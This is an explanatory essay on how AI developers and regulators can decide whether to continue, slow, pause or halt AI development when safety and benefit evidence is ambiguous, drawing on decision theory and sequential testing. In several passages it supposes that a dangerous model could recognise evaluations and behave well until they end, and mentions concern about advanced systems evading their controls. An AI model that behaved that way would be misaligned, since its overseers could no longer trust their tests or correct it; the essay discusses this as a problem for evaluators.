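# Continuing or Halting AI Development When the Evidence Stays Ambiguous

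## The decision and the concepts it needs

Whether to continue or halt AI development is a choice under uncertainty. The companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and the regulators who oversee those companies face this choice repeatedly, as test results, incident reports and news of benefits come in each month. The evidence is often ambiguous, meaning that it fits both the view that a programme is acceptable and the view that it is not.

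Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may impose ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could match people across most mental work), addresses the same dilemma. It argues that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but that when the possible harms are severe, waiting for conclusive evidence is too dangerous.

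### A review every quarter

Suppose a developer is training a new model, its engineers are using a finished but unreleased one, and its customers are paying for an older one. Every three months, a committee reads the latest evidence on safety and benefit and picks one of four courses. It can continue as planned or slow down, for instance by leaving more time between models. It can also pause, which means stopping until a set date or until a stated condition is met, or halt, which means stopping with no set end.

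Suppose this quarter the committee has one worrying test result, no serious incident, and good reports from customers. A reasonable member could read this evidence as a sound programme with one odd result, or as a dangerous programme that has been lucky so far. The evidence may look much the same when the committee meets again in three months.

The interval is realistic. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, plans to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

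### Pretraining, internal use and release

"Stopping AI development" can mean stopping any of several activities. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a developer gives a model broad knowledge by feeding it huge amounts of text, images or other data. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then adapts the model to particular work. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using the model, perhaps for research towards its successor. Public release gives outsiders access. The developer either runs the model as a service or publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download.

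Stopping one part of AI development doesn't stop the others. A developer that cancels a model's release may still have thousands of employees using it every day, and a model that no customer has used can still cause trouble. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, links SB 53's rules on internal use to a growing concern that advanced systems might evade the controls meant to govern them. The statute uses "deploy" only for giving a third party access to a model, and treats internal use separately.

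Even people who follow the field closely can confuse these activities. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described three delays in one essay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the pretraining delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the release instead. A reader of that article would conclude that a finished model was waiting to be released, when the six weeks applied to a model whose pretraining had not yet begun.

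The word "pause" causes similar trouble. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects "stopping or pausing AI development" and argues for slowing it down. His position still allows for pausing a pretraining run, because pausing one activity slows the programme that contains it. A pause can also be narrower than any of the three activities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Staff could use the model for other work during that time.

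### Two ways to be wrong

The committee can err by continuing a programme that turns out to be harmful, or by halting one that would have done more good than harm. If it demands stronger proof of safety before continuing, it will make the first mistake less often and the second more often, unless the evidence improves.

How sure the committee needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the programme is harmful. Let *B* be the benefit of running it for another quarter if it is acceptable, and *L* the loss from running it for that quarter if it is harmful, both measured against halting. On a plain comparison of expected values, continuing is better when

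(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* / (1 − *p*) < *B* / *L*.

The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the programme is harmful. If the possible loss is three times the possible benefit, the break-even odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the break-even probability is 1%. So two committee members can agree on the probability of harm and still vote differently, because they disagree about how large the loss would be relative to the benefit.

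This comparison assumes that the developer will not choose again after the coming quarter. A developer that will choose again in three months also has to weigh how today's choice could affect which options remain available. Some people also reject expected value as a guide when the possible loss is a catastrophe. The inequality is still useful because it shows that evidence changes the decision only if it moves the odds across a threshold.

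### Noise and Knightian uncertainty

Bayes' rule describes how evidence moves odds. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the evidence changes the odds.

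Suppose the committee starts with a 20% probability that the programme is harmful, which is odds of 1 to 4. It runs a test that 60% of harmful programmes and 40% of acceptable ones would fail. If the programme fails, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, and the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27%. If it passes, the ratio is 40/60 and the probability drops to about 14%. With a break-even point of 25%, a failed test is just enough to change the decision, though the programme is still more likely to be acceptable than harmful.

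Stronger evidence may not produce a confident verdict either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of estimating whether a randomly chosen American died during 2000. Learning that the person was at least 75 has a likelihood ratio of a little over 10 in favor of death, but it raises the probability only to about 8%, because the starting probability was under 1%.

In the committee's example, the test is noisy, but everyone knows how noisy. This is the milder kind of unclear evidence, and repeating the test can resolve it. If ten independent tests of the same quality all came back as failures, the probability of harm would rise above 90%. Five failures and five passes would cancel out and leave it at 20%, so more tests may not change the estimate. But the committee could say in advance what each result would mean and work out how many tests it was likely to need.

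Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty in which nobody can defend a single probability, only a range. The usual illustration uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, so the chance of drawing red is one half. The other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. A person might still bet on red from the second urn at even money, but would have no count of balls to justify those odds over any others. Decision theorists often call this "ambiguity", a narrower sense than in "ambiguous evidence", which also includes ordinary noise.

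The committee would be drawing from the second urn if it did not know how a harmful programme performs on its test. This could happen, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, and a dangerous model that recognises the test might behave well until it ends. Suppose the committee knows only that a harmful programme would fail between 20% and 60% of the time, while an acceptable one would fail 40% of the time. A failure would then have a likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 1.5. It might be a sign of danger, or it might be mildly reassuring, because a dangerous model that recognised the test could be more likely to pass than an acceptable one.

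Suppose also that members cannot agree on a starting point and will commit only to a range of 10% to 40%. The failed test widens the range they can defend to about 5% to 50%. The break-even point of 25% lies inside both ranges, so the calculation does not settle the decision. Repeating the test would give a better estimate of how often this programme fails it, but not of how often a harmful one would. Anthropic has used the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for a position of this kind, in which its tests did not support a strong case either that risks were low or that they were high.

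### Waiting with the programme running, and with it stopped

A committee faced with a range like that will be tempted to wait for more evidence. The effect of waiting depends on whether the programme is running, though the minutes might read the same either way. If training and use carry on, waiting means continuing for another quarter. If they have stopped, it means pausing, or halting if nobody has said what would restart them.

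Waiting while the programme runs exposes people to any harm it may cause. The hazard rate measures that exposure as the chance per unit of time that a harm occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. With a hazard rate of 1% per quarter, the chance of harm is about 4% over a year and about 11% over three years. Each quarterly review, taken alone, concerns only the 1% chance of harm in the next quarter. The rate may also change, since the model in use three years from now may be much more capable than today's.

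Stopping the programme while waiting loses the benefits it would have produced in the meantime. It may also remove less of the hazard than it seems to, because a pause in pretraining doesn't affect a model that customers already use, and the company can still run a model internally while its release is paused.

The two kinds of waiting also produce different evidence. Learning by waiting means gaining evidence as time passes, without extending the technology, as when researchers study existing models or get the results of a slow trial. Learning by continuing means gaining evidence that comes only from building or using more of the technology. A pause may show how the present model behaves, but it could leave the committee knowing little more about how a much larger model would behave.

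The evidence dilemma usually assumes that AI development continues. When Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable, they have in mind a government that waits while companies carry on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also allows for this kind of waiting, by deferring some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. It reasons that safety and security research should still reveal those risks before they cause harm, but this depends on the research speeding up alongside AI development. A developer can instead stop its own programme while it waits, an option that a government without the necessary powers lacks.

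That choice depends most on whether a mistake could be corrected later. An act is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or very difficult. Publishing a model's weights is a clear example because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall them afterwards. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later. Stopping development can also do lasting damage, for instance if a research team breaks up during a long pause or a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

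The default is the course a committee takes if the evidence is still ambiguous at the deadline. Two committees with the same evidence can have different defaults. One that requires proof of harm before it stops development will continue, while one that requires proof of safety before it continues will stop.

### From one review to the next

The committee meets repeatedly, so its past choices affect its later ones. A sunk cost is a past cost that no present choice can recover. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose the developer has spent $300 million on a model and needs another $100 million to finish it. The $300 million is gone whether or not the work continues, so it shouldn't affect the decision. The low remaining cost is a reason to continue, because a model that costs $100 million to complete is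 a better prospect than the same model at $400 million. A committee member who says "we have come this far" may mean either that the money already spent justifies continuing or that little remains to be spent.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after feedback that it is going badly. It is hard to identify when the evidence is ambiguous. If a committee approves a larger budget after a failed test, an outsider who sees only the budget cannot tell whether the committee is escalating or has correctly judged that one weak result is not enough reason to end a good programme.

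One protection against drifting from review to review is precommitment, a restriction that a decision-maker places now on its own later choice. In January the developer might publicly promise not to release its new model if the model fails a particular test in April. The failure would be the trigger, the finding or event that activates the precommitment. If some members call the April result a failure and others attribute it to a flaw in the test, the promise as worded does not settle what they should do.

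## Why evidence on AI's safety and benefits can stay ambiguous

The clearest fact about AI is that its capabilities are rising fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

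METR's time horizon trend is better established than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

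People still dispute AI's margin of safety, meaning how far today's models and safeguards are from a serious failure, and its net benefit to society. Faster progress doesn't settle either dispute, because a more capable model can do more good and more damage. Both the benefit *B* and the loss *L* in the committee's calculation may therefore grow, and the trend in capabilities doesn't show which grows faster.

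### Tests that every strong model passes

A test helps distinguish safe models from dangerous ones only if the two tend to score differently on it. Suppose a developer uses a set of biology questions to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. When models are weak, a low score is good evidence that they can't. Once almost every new model scores near the top, the test is saturated. A high score is then about as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one, so it barely changes the estimate of risk. Anthropic had reached this point in biology by February 2026, when its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly.

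According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own were also saturated by the time it assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the risk of the model automating research was very low. In a group that small, one person's answer moves the result by about six percentage points.

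In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

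When few tasks are hard enough, estimates also become less precise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the example of Opus 4.6, for which METR's best estimate of the time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A committee that had promised to act once a model reached 40 hours could not have told whether this one had. Choices made in the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those for older models.

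Testers can add tasks that call for judgment, but these are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A reader could take these results as rapid progress or continuing failure. Models are becoming harder to oversee as well as to measure, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

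### Studies that finish too late

Studies that involve people can answer questions that quick tests cannot, but they take longer. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, noted how much this judgment depended on human-intensive evaluations. Anthropic's own laboratory trial had ended ambiguously, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

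New models can arrive within weeks of each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanied their release, is dated September 1, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated September 22. A three-month trial that began with the first release would have had more than two months left when the second came out.

A study of last year's model can still be useful, though it is better at showing danger than safety. If it finds that the model gave real help to people trying to make a weapon, this year's stronger model probably would too, unless its safeguards have improved. But a finding that last year's model gave no help doesn't settle whether this year's would.

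### Evidence that developers withhold

Outsiders often have to judge a model from information its developer chooses to share. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and material from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own.

METR had far more access for its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to examine each model. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to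 protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that the redactions cover METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the continuing speed-up. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full report.

Missing evidence can change a reader's conclusion as well as their confidence in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are plotted alongside the public ones.

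Public and private accounts of the same evidence can also differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it made a borderline result look clear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

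### What a clean record proves

A committee without good tests might look at the programme's record instead. If nothing has gone wrong, that is evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence.

Suppose each use of a system has the same chance *q* of causing a serious incident, and that the uses are independent of one another. The probability of *n* uses without an incident is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

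(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes n independent trials without an incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on its incident rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were that high, a service that handled a million requests a day would have about 10,000 incidents daily. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without an incident.

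Quarters without an incident are even weaker evidence, because there are so few of them. The committee starts with a 20% probability that the programme is harmful. If a harmful programme had a 1% chance of causing an incident each quarter, it would have about an 89% chance of going three years without one. If an acceptable programme never causes such an incident, 12 quarters without one reduce the probability of harm only from 20% to about 18%.

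The rule also assumes that somebody would notice an incident. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a gap in Anthropic's safeguards lasted 11 months and that the company has since downgraded its February verdict. A filter that is off raises no alarms, so their absence during those months would have been no evidence of safety. Trials may also differ from real use, particularly if a model can recognise a test.

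A few incidents can outweigh a long period without any. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Developers also have to decide whether trials of earlier models still count when they assess a new one. Suppose a developer has 300 clean trials of an old model and 50 of its successor. If both models fail at the same rate, it can pool the trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.9%. If the rates may differ, only the 50 new trials count and the bound is about 6%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, but lists as a limitation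 that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Old trials probably provide some evidence about a new model, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much.

### Conflicting findings on alignment training

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. A new model would be easier to trust in unfamiliar situations if good behaviour learned in training carried over to them. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers published evidence for and against the claim that such behaviour carries over.

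*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, though the training had been about giving advice. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

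In December, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, which is the kind of failure Lindsey describes. Some training carries over beyond the test and some doesn't, and either kind can produce a good score on a familiar test. The encouraging results also come from older models. A committee could cite the May paper to support continuing and the December update to support slowing down, and still not know which describes the model it is reviewing.

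### Conflicting findings on benefits

Evidence on AI's benefits is also mixed, and can depend on what researchers measure. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. The extra code may be of little value, or slower work such as review and testing may be limiting the gains. AI could also have improved the quality of the software, which a count of releases would not measure.

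Workers report larger benefits from AI than companies do. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Most companies may be gaining little, or competition may be forcing them to pass the gains on to customers.

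Research on young workers gives no simple verdict either:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, the Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.
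- In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (2026) in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings are compatible because they concern different countries and measures. The Canadian result suggests caution about blaming AI for every fall in youth hiring, since something else was evidently reducing hiring in jobs that AI barely affects.

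All this research is also about models that people already use, but a committee deciding whether to pause pretraining needs to know how much more good the next model would do.

### What more study would settle

More money and effort would reduce some of this ambiguity. More trials would tighten the bound on incident rates, and longer follow-up would show whether the extra code eventually becomes useful software. Harder tests would help with saturation, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million. That is a small sum compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs, but the new test might soon be saturated too. If models improved on METR's trend from a 27-hour horizon, they would be able to complete half of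 these tasks about a month later.

Better disclosure would help outsiders but would not end the argument. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain. The published figures are also open to interpretation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on one combined benchmark measure, or 1.4 times when the data include models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, as possible explanations for the gap.

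More testing of the same kind also cannot show what a score means outside the test. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that benchmarks can rank models without showing how much better one is than another, so a small rise in score might accompany a huge gain in real ability or almost none. Running the benchmark again would make the score more precise but would not show how much real ability had changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

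Records of real work can narrow the gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based projections with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected task length was 33 times the length OpenAI observed and 41 times the length Google observed. Naam concludes that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Others interpret the difference differently, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

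No study of the models can settle how heavily to weigh a loss against a benefit. The committee's members could know exactly how many young people would miss out on a first job and how much cheaper software would become, and still disagree about whether the benefit was worth the loss.

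## When to stop collecting evidence

A committee that can always order one more study needs a stopping rule, which states what result or date ends the collection of evidence or the programme itself. Researchers in optimal stopping theory, a branch of statistics and economics, derive such rules by weighing the time and resources needed to gather more evidence against the harm of a wrong decision. In the theory's classic models, stopping means ending the inquiry and making a decision, which may be to continue AI development.

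### Wald's test

The best-known rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In an ordinary statistical test, the researcher fixes the number of observations in advance. In Wald's test, the researcher checks after each observation whether the evidence is already strong enough. For the committee, it would work as follows:

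1. State two hypotheses, "dangerous" and "safe", precisely enough that each gives every possible result a probability.
2. Choose the error rates to tolerate. Let α be the chance of declaring a safe programme dangerous, and β the chance of declaring a dangerous one safe.
3. After each result, take the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and add it to a running total. Multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the total records all the evidence so far.
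4. Declare the programme dangerous if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and safe if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). If it lies between these two boundaries, collect another result.

With both error rates at 5%, the upper boundary is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, about 2.94, and the lower boundary is −2.94. The committee therefore stops when the evidence favours one hypothesis by at least 19 to 1. Any record that reaches the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable for a dangerous programme as for a safe one, so if 95% of dangerous programmes reach it, at most 5% of safe ones can.

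Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true.

### Thirty-four years of quarterly reviews

Suppose each quarterly review ends in a verdict of "concerning" or "reassuring". A dangerous programme gets a concerning verdict with probability 0.55, and a safe one with probability 0.45. Each concerning verdict adds ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20, to the running total, and each reassuring verdict subtracts the same amount, so only the difference between the two counts matters. To reach the threshold of 2.94 in either direction, the committee needs 15 more verdicts of one kind than of the other, since 2.94/0.20 is a little under 15.

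If the programme is dangerous, the lead of concerning verdicts grows by an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 per review. The committee stops with concerning verdicts 15 ahead about 95% of the time and 15 behind about 5% of the time, so the average final lead is 13.6. At 0.1 per review, reaching a decision takes about 136 reviews on average, or 34 years. The wait varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 97 reviews.

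Better tests shorten the wait enormously:

| Chance of a concerning verdict (dangerous / safe) | Lead needed | Average number of reviews | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 15 | 136 | 34 years |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 8 | 37 | 9 years |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 4 | 9 | 2 years |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 3 | 5 | 15 months |

When the two probabilities are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the wait. A committee with weak tests would usually gain more by improving the tests than by waiting longer.

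The committee could also run more tests each quarter. If it ran 136 independent tests in one quarter, it could expect an answer by about the end of that quarter. But tests that share a flaw are not independent. If a model can recognise all of them as tests, 136 results may provide little more evidence than one.

Equal error rates are also a strange choice when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the committee accepts a 20% chance of declaring a safe programme dangerous but only a 1% chance of declaring a dangerous one safe. With the weakest tests in the table, it would need a lead of 8 concerning verdicts to declare danger and a lead of 22 reassuring ones to declare safety. On average, it would need about 77 reviews to reach a decision on a dangerous programme and about 160 reviews, or 40 years, on a safe one.

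### Why the boundaries stay constant

Wald's boundaries don't change as reviews accumulate. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, illustrate this with a financial adviser who must decide whether an asset's value is rising or falling from only a series of ups and downs. An adviser who stops at three more ups than downs, or the reverse, uses the same rule after ten observations as after a hundred.

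After 50 concerning and 50 reassuring verdicts, the committee's running total is back at zero because the verdicts cancel out. If the next review costs the same and is as informative as the first, the committee faces the same choice it faced at the start. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, a 2022 paper on a competitive version of Wald's problem, gives the general reason. The current belief sums up all the past evidence, and the money spent on that evidence is a sunk cost.

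The argument depends on knowing how much the two hypotheses differ. The committee in the example is certain that the chance of a concerning verdict is either 0.55 or 0.45. It has ruled out 0.50, so it must attribute a long tie to bad luck.

### When the size of the difference is unknown

A real committee would probably start to wonder whether the two options were about equally good. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) models a person who can conclude that they are. The person must choose between two options without knowing the value of either, and begins with a bell-shaped spread of beliefs about each. Noisy signals of both values arrive continuously, and each unit of time spent watching them reduces the person's payoff by the same amount.

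It is then best to stop collecting evidence when the estimated difference in value between the options reaches a threshold that falls steadily towards zero over time. Suppose one option looks slightly better. Early on, that estimate rests on little evidence and could easily reverse, so it is worth collecting more. Much later, the same estimate is more reliable. New evidence is less likely to reverse it, and choosing the wrong option would probably lose little value because the two seem nearly equal.

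The boundary on the running total of the signals also shrinks to zero. For large *t*, Fudenberg and colleagues show that it is close to

1 / (2*c*(1/σ₀² + *t*/α²)),

where *c* is the cost per unit of time, σ₀² is the variance of the initial beliefs about each option, and α here measures the noise in the signals. If σ₀ and α are both 1 and *c* is 0.05, the formula gives a boundary of 1 at time 9 and 0.1 at time 99. The exact boundary does not have to fall at every moment, but it must eventually approach zero. If it did not, the person would see some chance of watching and paying forever.

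Late decisions are less accurate on average than early ones, even though they rest on more evidence, because hard choices take longer. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) studied more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players and found that faster moves tended to be better. Players took longer when the best move was less clear. The researchers measured this by using a chess program to compare the best move with the second best.

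### Near-equal options and uninformative tests

This reasoning would suggest that a committee with ten years of mixed reviews of AI should stop studying and pick whichever option is slightly ahead, because the choice hardly matters. That would be sensible if the reviews measured everything at stake. For example, if the question were whether a coding assistant saves more time than it wastes, ten years of mixed reviews would be good evidence that the two amounts are about equal.

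Evenly balanced reviews don't show that continuing and halting are close in value if the reviews cannot detect the harm that matters most. Suppose they record everyday faults, such as wrong answers, and a dangerous programme differs from a safe one only in its small chance of causing a catastrophe. Both kinds would get concerning verdicts equally often, so 20 concerning verdicts and 20 reassuring ones after 40 reviews would not help the committee tell which kind it has. If continuing gains 1 unit when the programme is safe and loses 99 when it is dangerous, the difference from halting is never close to zero.

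Fudenberg and colleagues discuss a related problem, studied by the statistician Bather in 1962, in which the person knows how much is at stake but not how informative the signals are. Here too the boundary shrinks to zero, because a long tie suggests that the signals are weak and that watching longer will not help. It shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*t* instead of 1/*t*. After a hundred times as much time, this boundary is about a tenth of its earlier height, while the boundary for options of unknown value is about a hundredth.

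The committee should eventually stop running the same reviews, whether the options are nearly equal or the tests are uninformative. Choosing wrongly does little harm when the options are nearly equal, but uninformative tests do nothing to reduce the harm from a mistake. Reviews that cannot distinguish danger from safety leave the probability of danger at its starting value, say 20%. The committee should then continue the programme if the break-even point is 25% and halt it if the break-even point is 1%. It could also look for a different kind of evidence.

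Studies of simpler choices can make uninformative tests seem less serious than they are. Malhotra and colleagues show that if some problems in a series offer no useful evidence, the best decision boundary, meaning the amount of evidence required before choosing, must fall to zero, even when observations carry no penalty. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* finds that when no observation carries any information, the best policy is to guess immediately. But the decision-maker in Malhotra's model is trying to earn as much as possible over many similar problems, so time spent on a hopeless one leaves less for the next. A wrong guess in that model brings one modest penalty, while a developer that guesses wrong about a catastrophe may not get another problem to work on.

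Overconfidence in a test can be worse than indecision. Suppose the committee believes it has the strongest test in the table, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but every programme actually has an even chance of a concerning verdict. One kind of verdict will still eventually lead by three, after nine reviews on average. The committee will then announce a conclusion it believes has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, although the conclusion is no more reliable than a coin toss.

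Developers can check whether their tests detect danger by running them on a model they have deliberately made dangerous. If the tests miss the danger, a reassuring result on another model is weak evidence that it is safe. If they catch it, the committee has some evidence that the tests can detect that kind of danger, though they might still miss other kinds.

### Stopping under Knightian uncertainty

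Under Knightian uncertainty, the committee has only a range of probabilities, and it should sometimes stop studying sooner than a committee with a single estimate would. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) shows that stopping can be best even when every analyst who picked one probability from the range and updated it by Bayes' rule would continue.

In their clearest example, the first urn is still half red, but the second is now either 37.5% or 62.5% red. Before betting on a colour from either urn, a player may pay to watch a noisy signal of the second urn's mix. She judges each plan by its worst expected result across her range of probabilities, a rule economists call maxmin.

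Suppose an analyst can say only that the probability of the mostly red mix is between 47.5% and 52.5%. At the signal cost and noise level in Epstein and Ji's numerical example, she should refuse the signal and bet on the first urn. Yet under the same formulas, an analyst with a single probability would pay for the signal if that probability were anywhere between about 45% and 55%, which includes the first analyst's whole range. The first analyst would also pay for it if her range narrowed to between 48% and 52%.

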